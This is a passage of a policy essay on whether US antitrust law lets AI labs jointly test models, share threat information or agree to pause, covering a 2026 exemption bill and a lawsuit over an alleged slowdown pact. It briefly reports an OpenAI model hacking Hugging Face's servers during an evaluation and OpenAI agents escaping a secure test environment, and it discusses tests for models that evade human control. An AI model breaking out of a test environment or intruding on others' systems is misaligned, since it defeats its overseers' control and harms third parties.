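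Distillation has also brought back the competitiveness justification. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. Chinese companies also do their own research, so the testimony does not establish how much of the change distillation caused. Americans in the 1980s had the same difficulty judging how much the VLSI Project had helped Japan.

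### Two labs test an unreleased model

Suppose two American labs, Alder and Birch, agree in writing to test each other's next models for six weeks before release. Each will look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and for attempts to evade human control. They will exchange their methods and findings, and each will decide on its own how to respond.

This arrangement probably fits the 1984 Act, whose definition of a joint venture covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks jointly designing tests or comparing measures of a model's reliability would likely qualify. A plaintiff might argue that checking a nearly finished product is ordinary preparation for sale. Alder and Birch could strengthen their position by stating in their agreement that one of its purposes is to study dangerous behavior and ways to measure it.

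A court would then have to use the rule of reason, and the two labs would have a good case. Better safety information can help customers choose between models, and both labs would remain free to compete. Two labs would also be unlikely to control research on AI testing, because government institutes, universities and other companies do it too, and the court could count foreign researchers as well.

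To limit damages, the labs would have to file a notice within 90 days of signing. It could be brief:

- **Members:** Alder and Birch.
- **Nature of the venture:** joint testing of AI models and exchange of test methods and results.
- **Objective:** to detect and measure dangerous capabilities and failures of human control.

The notice would not have to name the models, describe their weaknesses or give release dates. A competitor could still learn from the Federal Register that the two labs were working together, and might guess that a launch was near. Alder and Birch could reduce this risk by filing once for a continuing program instead of once for each model.

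The notice would matter most if the labs lost a lawsuit. If a start-up proved that they had unreasonably excluded it from the testing program and that this cost it $50 million, the labs would owe $50 million plus interest instead of $150 million. They would owe legal costs in either case.

The government could still sue to stop the program, and the Act would not protect the labs if they exchanged commercial information that the testing didn't require. For example, Alder may need to know when Birch wants the results, but it doesn't need Birch's advertising schedule.

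Even purely technical access could weaken competition. If Alder's executives learn that Birch's model is worse than expected, they might raise prices or postpone their own release. The labs could limit this risk by keeping the testers away from product decisions, recording their contacts and sharing only safety findings. An independent tester could also examine both models and send each lab only the results for its own. That would protect more secrets, but the labs' engineers would learn less from each other.

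The labs could agree not to train their own models on what they see during testing. The Act's exception for limits that protect a partner's secrets would cover a promise not to distill each other's unreleased models, but not a promise to stop building competing models.

### A promise to hold back a model that fails

Now suppose Alder and Birch also agree that neither will release a model that fails the tests before fixing the problem. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, as the amended 1984 Act is now called, would still protect the testing but not this promise, because the Act excludes agreements "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a member's products.

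If a court found that the promise had cost customers an extra $50 million for AI services, those customers could seek $150 million plus their legal costs, despite the notice. The court might even apply the per se rule, because two competitors had agreed to withhold products from the market.

Alder and Birch could argue that the promise was ancillary because it made the testing possible. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results without any such promise, which weakens that argument. The labs could also argue that a dangerous model should not be on the market, but the Supreme Court ruled in a 1978 case about engineers that competitors may not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

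The risk would depend on the details of the promise. Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to pause AI development when a model shows dangerous capabilities. The proposal has several versions, and the table shows how each of them, along with simple testing, would apply to Alder and Birch.

| Arrangement | Protection under the 1984 Act | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| They exchange test results, and each decides alone whether to release | Covers the testing | Low |
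| Each promises the other to hold back its own model if it fails | Does not cover the promise | High |
| Both promise to pause if either lab's model fails | Does not cover the promise | Higher, because a lab might withhold a model that passed |
| Each makes the same promise to an outside auditor instead of to the other lab | Probably does not cover the promise | Still substantial, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
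| The government requires both to pause | Not needed | Little or none for obeying the requirement |

The legally safest private arrangement is also the least reliable. If Alder finds a serious flaw in Birch's model, Alder can warn Birch and stop using the model. But Birch may release it anyway for fear that Alder will launch first. An enforceable promise by Alder not to launch first would remove that fear, but antitrust law treats such a promise more severely than any other part of an arrangement.

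Labs might want to coordinate even when no model has failed. Just Security gives the example of several companies that would like to let the government examine new models for longer than the 30 days in a voluntary federal review program. Each might fear losing customers if it waited alone. If they all agreed to wait 90 days, customers would get every new model later, including the safe ones.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building highly capable general AI first. Felstead notes that stopping alone would not be an agreement, but arranging to assist the other project probably would be. The charter leaves the details to future agreements, so nobody can yet say whether those agreements would be lawful.

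### Changing the 1984 Act to allow a pause

Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover pauses demonstrably connected to reducing a risk. Companies would have to agree on the pauses through a transparent process, limit their length and allow review. A newly discovered weakness or dangerous ability would trigger a pause. Alder and Birch might specify a particular test, a maximum delay of 60 days and an outside reviewer who could end the pause early.

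This has some advantages over a complete exemption. Courts could still examine the agreement, and injured customers could still recover their actual losses. A transparent process would also reveal agreements like the one alleged in the smog case, which the existing notice would not reveal.

But the amendment might not achieve its purpose unless it also changed what courts may consider. A pause delays a product, and its main benefit may be protecting people who never buy that product. Just Security observes that public safety arguments do poorly even under the rule of reason. If Congress only moved pauses out of the per se category, Alder and Birch might still lose, though they would owe less. Congress would have to tell courts to count the reduction in danger as a benefit, and courts would need a way to weigh it against higher prices or slower innovation.

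Just Security raises a more basic objection to using the 1984 Act. AI researchers often need to contact people at other companies quickly and informally, and formal contracts would get in the way. The Act's rule of reason clause applies to people making or performing a contract, and its notice depends on a written agreement. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and immediately calls a competitor may have neither a contract nor a written agreement.

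That objection is strong for emergencies but weak for planned testing. Companies that give a competitor access to an unreleased model will want a written agreement anyway to protect their secrets. They have 90 days after signing to file, so filing need not delay the work. The Forum's members, though rivals, have already signed a general agreement on sharing information, and a similar agreement could cover many later exchanges.

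A general agreement would still leave gaps. It would not protect a call to a start-up that had not signed it, and the members would have to report each new participant. Research on an unexpected subject might fall outside the original notice. If the agreement were broad enough to cover every possible danger, the agencies might reject its description as too vague.

The 2015 Act may offer a way to fill those gaps because it protects quick exchanges without requiring a contract or a notice. Lawyers disagree about how much of AI safety it already covers. Felstead sees some merit in applying its existing language to research shared between labs, and Daniel believes one could make a good argument that it covers much of what AI companies need. Just Security maintains that it does not cover the current risks. Information about a stolen password or a method of breaking into a lab's servers fits the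 Act easily, but information about a model's tendency to deceive its users does not, because such deception need not involve an attack on a computer system. Distillation falls in between, and Daniel wants Congress to add it explicitly.

Felstead also supports a separate exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modeled on the 2015 Act. That would suit urgent warnings, which need speed and seldom restrict anyone's sales. Such an exemption is harder to justify for pauses, since the 2015 Act lets a bank warn its competitors about an attack but doesn't let banks agree to stop offering a service.

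### The withdrawn guidelines

Federal agencies could remove some of the uncertainty without Congress, but in December 2024 they withdrew their most relevant guidance. The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000, explained how the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission analyzed joint ventures. The agencies considered them outdated and inconsistent with later developments in antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the commission's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

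The guidelines included "safety zones" for ventures the agencies presumed lawful. One generally covered competitors with no more than 20 percent of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier labs much. That seems right for the Forum, whose six members include most of the leading American developers, but it may be too pessimistic for a venture like Alder and Birch's, because several other organizations could do comparable research on safety tests. Neither zone would have protected a promise to hold back products if that promise was illegal per se.

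The withdrawal took away examples that companies' lawyers could cite when approving a project, though it did not change the Sherman Act or the 1984 Act. It also left the 2014 cybersecurity statement relying partly on a document the agencies no longer endorsed.

In 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines. Just Security lists six commenters who urged the agencies to address cooperation on AI security: the research organization RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute. The Center for a New American Security has also called for such guidance. The six include both national security specialists and organizations that usually favor less regulation. Just Security was collecting support for its position, so its list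 doesn't show how opinion divided among all commenters.

New guidelines could answer questions that the 1984 Act leaves open, such as which test results labs may exchange, how to separate testers from sales staff, and when a warning about a customer becomes a joint refusal to serve it. They could also describe a lawful arrangement in which labs share results but decide separately whether to release their models. Labs could rely on this guidance without asking the Justice Department to review each project, which Just Security says often takes months. That delay matters much more for an urgent threat than for a testing program that labs can plan in advance.

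Guidance would offer less protection to agreements to delay a release. Even if the agencies announced that they did not intend to challenge a particular kind of pause, a customer or state attorney general could still sue. The Trump administration promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation. When Just Security published its article that summer, the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security risks. Members of Congress had by then introduced a bill to exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law, including certain coordinated delays.

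## July 2026: a bill to exempt cooperation on AI security risks

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. One of its two exemptions would let companies share information and help one another with certain dangers from AI. The other would let them agree to delay or limit AI models, a kind of agreement that neither the 1984 Act nor the 2015 cybersecurity law protects. A 2026 House companion bill with the same title, sponsored by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, has eight cosponsors from both parties.

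### Six risks

Both exemptions apply only to the risks in this table. A "covered nation" is China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs.

| Covered risk | Does it depend on a foreign adversary? |
|---|---|
| A covered nation steals, distills, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Yes |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | No |
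| AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health and safety | No |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down | No |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any danger above | Only if the danger is a covered nation's use of AI |
| Someone gains unauthorized access to AI, which creates a substantial risk of any danger above or benefits a covered nation | Sometimes |

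The risks that don't depend on an adversary include much of what labs want to test for. Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical labs that planned to test each other's unreleased models, wanted to know whether the models would help with weapons or try to evade human control. The bill covers both risks but leaves out many other flaws. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, their tests for undermining oversight would have qualified, but their tests for flattery and factual accuracy probably would not have.

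The adversary risk covers more than copying, including dangerous AI that China develops on its own. But it may not cover a private Chinese company unless the Chinese government owns, controls or directs it, which American labs could find hard to prove. The bill counts systematic querying designed to distill a model as unauthorized access, whoever does it, so labs could instead rely on the unauthorized access risk if the copied model might, for example, help someone build a weapon. Ordinary commercial copying by an American start-up would not qualify.

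### Sharing information and help

Under the first exemption, companies could exchange information or assistance to identify, test, analyze, prevent or reduce a covered risk. That plainly includes joint safety testing. Assistance can be software, hardware, data or staff, so Alder could lend engineers to Birch, as SEMATECH's members lent theirs to its Austin laboratory.

The companies would not need a contract or a notice. A researcher who found a dangerous flaw could call a competitor at once, which the 1984 Act may not protect. But the company that receives a warning would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. A large lab can set up those controls in advance, but a start-up that gets an unexpected call may have none, and the exemption would then protect the caller but not the start-up.

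Companies must also act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, though the bill's definition lets an "insubstantial part" of what they do serve other purposes. Courts would have to decide how much counts as insubstantial. A judge might overlook it if a tenth of Alder and Birch's tests measured factual accuracy, but the whole program could lose the exemption if half did.

The labs could avoid this problem by running the accuracy tests as a separate project. They could also file a notice under the 1984 Act for both projects, since the bill leaves that Act in place. If a court rejected the exemption, the notice could still limit the plaintiff to actual damages for the testing.

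The first exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The exclusion of boycotts matters for distillation. Labs could tell one another which accounts looked suspicious, but a court might call an agreement to close a customer's accounts a boycott. Such an agreement would probably need the second exemption, which covers limits on the "use" of AI and does not exclude boycotts.

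### Agreeing to delay

The second exemption covers agreements to delay or limit AI's "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" for the exclusive purpose of reducing covered risks. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), describes this as delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models. The bill's text is much broader, because labs could also agree to stop training new models, and the exemption is not limited to models that meet some definition of high risk.

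One reason to protect an agreement to limit testing is that tests can themselves be dangerous. Just Security mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI model, during an evaluation, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But labs that agree not to run a test may also avoid discovering a problem that would force them to act. A court would have to tell the two kinds of agreement apart by the companies' motives.

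Before a delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and requires no outside reviewer, unlike Felstead's proposal to amend the 1984 Act.

The notice would be secret. The department could use it only to seek an injunction and could not release it in response to public-records requests. Secrecy makes sense for a description of a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for the companies' names and the length of the delay. Customers who didn't know that their suppliers had agreed to wait would have little reason to sue, so private enforcement would be weak. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish those facts, as the department already does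 for research ventures.

The bill's list of forbidden conduct, which includes price-fixing and boycotts, limits only the exemption for sharing information. The sponsors' one-page summary, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts under "What Stays Illegal" but omits that the bill's list limits only that exemption.

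A price agreement would rarely qualify for the second exemption anyway, because companies would have to show that it was a limit on AI and that they had no substantial commercial purpose. Boycotts are a more realistic issue. If several labs agree to release a model only to trusted partners, they are jointly refusing to sell it to anyone else, and some supporters of the bill want to allow that. Congress could ban price agreements under both exemptions without preventing such a release, but a ban on boycotts might prevent it.

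### What the companies would have to prove

The exemption would be an affirmative defense. If a plaintiff proved an ordinary antitrust violation, the companies would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for security. This puts the burden of proof on the side that knows its own motives, and it should discourage companies from inventing a safety reason afterward. But courts may need internal documents and testimony to judge a company's purpose, so a lab could spend years in litigation before learning that it was exempt.

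Suppose Birch's model fails a safety test and both labs agree to wait 60 days while Birch fixes it. Alder's model has passed, but Alder's executives write to one another that the delay will give them time to finish an unrelated feature and catch up with a competitor. A customer could use those messages to argue that a substantial part of Alder's purpose was commercial.

If the delay cost customers $50 million, the labs would owe nothing if their defense succeeded, but $150 million plus legal costs if it failed. Felstead's approach would instead let customers recover their actual losses of $50 million. Ignoring interest and legal costs, and assuming the customers would otherwise win, the labs would expect to pay less under the bill only if their chance of proving the defense were greater than two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, a one-third chance of owing $150 million gives an expected loss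 of $50 million. A cautious company might still prefer a certain loss of $50 million to the risk of owing $150 million.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their defense, or if the government showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Harm to competition would not be enough. If Alder and Birch proved that a delay served only security, the government could not stop it on the ground that it cost customers too much, although an unnecessarily long delay would be evidence of another motive.

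### Compared with the 1984 Act

| | 1984 Act, as amended | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Type of relief | Safe harbor: rule of reason, with lighter damages if the venture files a notice | Exemption, if the companies prove good faith and an exclusive security purpose |
| Joint safety testing | Probably covers planned research and testing on any subject | Covers testing for the six risks, including informal exchanges |
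| Agreements to delay or limit products | Not protected | Exempt, if they serve only to reduce a covered risk and the companies give notice first |
| Notice | Optional; the government publishes the members' names and the general subject | None for sharing information; required and secret for a delay |
| Award if the protection applies but the plaintiff still wins | Actual damages, interest and costs | None, because the conduct is exempt |
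| Who may take part | Anyone in research; joint production must meet conditions on nationality and location to limit damages | Almost any private organization, and state or local agencies, but not foreign powers |

The bill takes its rule on who may participate from the 2015 cybersecurity law. A private French or Japanese lab could take part, although the bill's sponsors talk about American companies. SEMATECH, by contrast, turned away foreign-owned companies for years. Openness makes more sense for the AI bill because a delay agreed only among American labs would not stop a European lab from releasing a comparable model.

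The bill is also more generous than the 1984 Act toward agreements to hold back products, where Congress was once most careful. Competitors could make such agreements without owing even actual damages, provided they could prove their purpose. The press release presents the bill as following the 2015 law, which is accurate for the exchange of warnings, but that law has no similar exemption for delays.

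### The argument about China

When introducing the bill, Senator Banks said, "The AI race is one that America can't afford to lose." SEMATECH was also justified by competitiveness, but the argument for this bill relies on a more specific claim about how the foreign competitor is catching up.

According to the sponsors' summary, Anthropic caught Chinese labs distilling its models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so many may have looked like those of ordinary busy customers. A lab that could compare its records with those of other companies would have a better chance of recognizing the pattern. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, has also said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

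Copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor customers and block dangerous requests. Chinese labs often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Users can cheaply undo the training that makes these models refuse dangerous requests. A distilled model may therefore have much of the original's ability but few of its safeguards.

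The evidence that the lead has shrunk comes from two sources that Just Security cites. Chris Meserole's testimony put the American lead at 4 to 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. The institute compared types of model, not countries, so its estimate supports Meserole's figures only indirectly. Neither source shows how much of the change came from distillation.

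Just Security uses the same facts to argue for delays agreed between labs. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to trusted partners, who used it to improve their defenses. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group first, at the government's request. Limiting access gives defenders a head start and makes the model harder to copy. But suppose Alder limits its new model to trusted partners while Birch sells a comparable one to the public. Alder loses customers without slowing a Chinese lab, which can distill Birch's model instead. Both labs would have to limit access for the plan to work, and a court might treat an agreement to do so as illegal per se.

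This is a good explanation of why companies might need to coordinate, if the labs' models are comparable and copying requires broad access. Some of the burden would fall on American customers outside the trusted group. SEMATECH had a similar conflict when it made American chipmakers that hadn't joined wait a year for new equipment.

### Testing the argument

The distillation argument supports only part of the bill. It is a strong reason to let labs exchange information about suspicious accounts and methods of attack, but it is no reason for them to test each other's unreleased models. It may even be a reason against such testing, since every outsider with access is another possible leak. The case for joint testing depends on the dangers that don't require an adversary, such as weapons and loss of human control, which would justify testing even if no Chinese lab were close behind.

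Whether an agreed delay would protect the American lead depends on how Chinese labs are catching up. Suppose an American model is ready today, and a Chinese lab will have an equivalent in five months if the American developer releases its model immediately. The table shows how long American users would have the model before the Chinese lab had its own, under two extreme assumptions. In the first, the Chinese lab can only copy the American model, which takes five months from the public release. In the second, it learns nothing from the American model and will finish its own in five months, whenever the American model is released.

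| What the American labs agree to do | Chinese lab can only copy | Chinese lab works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | 5 months for everyone | 5 months for everyone |
| Give the model to trusted partners now and to the public in 3 months | 8 months for partners, 5 for the public | 5 months for partners, 2 for the public |
| Stop training for 3 months, then finish the model and release it | 5 months for everyone | 2 months for everyone |

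A limited release extends the partners' lead if Chinese labs depend on copying American models. If those labs don't, the partners' lead stays the same and the public's lead gets shorter. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, because Chinese labs both do their own research and distill American models. The benefit would also shrink if any lab with a comparable model stayed out of the agreement. If that lab released its model publicly after a month, the Chinese lab would have a copy in month six, and the partners' lead would be six months instead of eight.

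Stopping training never lengthens the lead in this example. It might still be wise if labs had found a danger they couldn't control, but the justification would then be safety, and the labs might lose some of their lead. Supporters could reply that the two parts of the bill work together, because labs that prevent copying would have more time to spend on safety. That is reasonable as long as labs gain more months from better defenses than they give up by stopping.

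Under the injunction clause, the Attorney General could argue that a pause would increase the covered risks overall by letting Chinese labs catch up, since dangerous AI developed by China is one of those risks. A judge would have to weigh a smaller American lead against, for example, a lower chance of losing control of a model, and the bill gives no guidance on how to compare them. An administration that cared mainly about the race with China could challenge most pauses on this ground, while one that cared mainly about loss of control might allow them.

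The US government can also limit access to a model without an agreement between companies. Concern about Mythos and Fable led it to impose export controls on both models for 18 days. Unlike a private agreement, such an order can bind a lab that refuses to cooperate. But the government may act too late, since the labs usually learn about a model's dangers first.

### Who wrote and supports the bill

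The Just Security article makes the most detailed public case for the bill, which its writers helped to shape. They developed a legislative proposal on the subject in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which later gave input to the sponsors' offices and endorsed the bill. The institute's president, Tim Schnabel, praised the bill in the sponsors' press release. The institute was also one of the six commenters that the article listed as urging the antitrust agencies to issue guidance. Such connections are not unusual, and the article discloses this one, but the endorsements are not independent of one another.

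Just Security considers it highly unlikely that companies could abuse the exemptions. The burden of proof and the threat of treble damages are serious safeguards against a sham agreement that somebody discovers, but they are weaker against one that stays hidden, because the public would not see the notice and the Justice Department would not have to investigate it.

Google is the only frontier lab on the sponsors' list of supporters. Its representative said the bill would help the industry collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". AI safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also endorsed it, as did the America First Policy Institute. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". That argument holds even if companies have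 exaggerated their fear of antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey presented its contributors with the opposing position that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles can already recognize genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Before introducing a separate bill, the sponsors tried to add the exemption to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. SEMATECH's federal money had also come through the defense budget. Latta's version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is dated June 18. Schiff and Banks submitted theirs to the Senate defense bill on July 13, according to the U.S. Congress, and the Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which left it available for later consideration.

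The sponsors changed the text significantly in the ten days before they introduced the separate bill. Both amendments had protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but did not expressly protect the agreement to delay. A court could have decided that the labs were free to discuss a pause but not to carry it out. The July 23 bill settled the question by covering companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements".

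The bill also gives the government less power over the exemption than either amendment would have. Under both amendments, companies would have lost their protection if the Attorney General determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The House version would have given the Federal Trade Commission the same power and a copy of each notice. Officials could have stopped an agreement because it harmed competition, but the exemption would have been less reliable because companies could have lost it without a court ruling. The bill requires the Attorney General to go to court to remove the protection, and it drops harm to competition as a separate ground for doing so.

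The bill made China more prominent. It moved the adversary risk from fifth on the amendments' list to first and added the word "distilled". The new order has no legal effect, but it fits the press release, whose headline presents the bill as a way to combat distillation and does not mention delays.

The defense bill was a natural place for measures about competition with China. In July, a news report posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) said that a package of changes to the Senate version would include three bills to limit China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. In mid-November, lawmakers were still fighting over other parts of the bill. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel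 tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that some Democrats wanted to remove provisions on developing weapons technology with Israel. It remains uncertain whether the final version will include the AI exemption.

Neither version of the separate bill is known to have left committee. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026). The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day Latta introduced it, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The politics have also become harder. A lawsuit in September accused four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made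 illegal agreement* (2026). The Trump administration has dismissed the industry's request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

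## September-December 2026: the call for a slowdown, the lawsuit and the official response

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The leaders of three competing companies publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies over what they called an illegal agreement.

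### The essay and the replies

Anthropic had raised the idea before, in an Anthropic Institute essay about AI systems that could design their own successors (discussed in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, check that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

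Anthropic thought pausing alone would only change which company was ahead. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked every lab to stop training its most advanced models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In July 2026 senior employees of several labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to AP. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automated development of AI.

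In his September essay, Amodei warned that within six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet. He wanted the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part, he wrote, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably that day. Altman said on September 14 that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" to begin work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

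Amodei and Altman may have disagreed less than they seemed to. Exchanging test results is probably already lawful, as Altman's position implies. But agreeing on a slower pace is legally dangerous, which is a good reason to want permission before discussing it. A waiver that covered only the discussions, however, would not protect any agreement to slow down that the companies reached in them.

An agency also can't excuse companies from private lawsuits by announcing a waiver. Congress has created one close substitute, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government supervises and has approved for national defense purposes. Officials would have to be closely involved, which Amodei thought unnecessary, and the administration would have to want the agreement.

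### The subscribers' case

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are people in Florida and California who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They sued in federal court in Northern California, asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

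Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The alleged output restriction is unusual because the companies could sell as many subscriptions as ever, but customers would pay for products that improved more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, but they object to the "shortcut" of doing so by agreement.

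This is a sensible extension of antitrust law, since companies compete on quality as well as price. The government made a similar claim in 1969, when it accused automakers of delaying pollution controls, but no court decided whether the accusation was true. Felstead thinks a judge might find a coordinated pause illegal per se. A judge might hesitate to do so, because courts normally reserve the per se rule for restraints they know well, and an agreement on how fast to improve AI is new. Even under the rule of reason, the companies probably could not use the safety defense that failed in the engineers' case.

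### Was there an agreement?

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging a conspiracy must include facts that make an agreement plausible. Showing that competitors behaved alike and asserting that they conspired isn't enough. The *Buist* complaint includes more than similar behavior. One executive invited competitors to coordinate, three others responded favorably within a day, and OpenAI confirmed that some of the companies were already talking.

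*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) also helps the plaintiffs. The manager of a Texas theater chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to make cheaper theaters charge a minimum ticket price. The distributors went along in several cities. The Court found an agreement without proof that the distributors had discussed it with one another. A public essay can make an invitation just as visible to every competitor.

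But the distributors also changed their contracts. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies committed themselves to something, and praise for an essay is not a promise to follow it. The public statements set no rate of progress, list no models to delay and provide no way to check compliance. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption referred to safety requirements, so it is weak evidence that he accepted a slower pace. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not include the company in the talks.

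A company slowing down would not prove that the agreement existed either. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. The escape gave OpenAI an obvious reason to pause on its own.

Felstead points out that a pause works better if companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and penalize any company that defects. Each of those features would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. The September statements were vague, which helps the defendants in court but also meant that none of them could count on the others to slow down.

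### Did subscribers lose anything?

The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay was published, too soon for a slowdown agreed on the day of publication to have had much effect on the products they were using. To win damages, they would have to estimate how good those products would have been without an agreement. Suppose the class had 10 million members and the slowdown made the service worth $1 less per month to each of them for six months. The harm would be $60 million, which trebling would raise to $180 million. But the $1 is very hard to prove, because models improve unevenly and a developer may postpone a release for many reasons.

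The request for an injunction avoids part of this problem. The Clayton Act lets a court stop a violation that threatens a loss, so the plaintiffs wouldn't have to wait for their subscriptions to get worse. They would still need to show that the threat came from an agreement.

Another case shows that subscribers' antitrust claims can fail early. ChatGPT users had accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The *Buist* plaintiffs have a more direct connection to the alleged harm because they buy from the companies they accuse.

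### Is asking for permission evidence of guilt?

Companies may lobby together even for laws that would hurt their competitors. In a 1961 case about railroads campaigning against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption.

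The plaintiffs nevertheless use the waiver request against the companies. Their complaint treats Amodei's question about antitrust law as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent. The Supreme Court has left judges some room to admit lobbying as evidence of a company's purpose. But a careful executive would ask about the law before making any agreement, so the request does little to prove that one existed. If courts gave it much weight, they would discourage companies from asking, whereas the 1984 Act rewards companies for telling the government what they are doing.

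*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), updated on October 3, describes the case as still at the complaint stage, with no certified class. No ruling on whether the case could proceed had been reported by early December.

### What a notice under the 1984 Act would have covered

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a research agreement when their talks began and notified the government. The table separates the conduct at issue in *Buist* from other steps the companies might take.

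| Conduct | Would the Act have protected it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing safety tests and results under the agreement | Probably | The Act covers joint research and exchanges of research information |
| Informal talks outside any written agreement | Probably not | The Act protects making or performing a contract, and the notice depends on a written agreement |
| Publicly endorsing Amodei's essay | No | An endorsement is not research, though it is lawful unless it forms part of an illegal agreement |
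| Agreeing to develop their own models more slowly | No | The Act excludes limits on members' other research, except to protect the venture's secrets and results |
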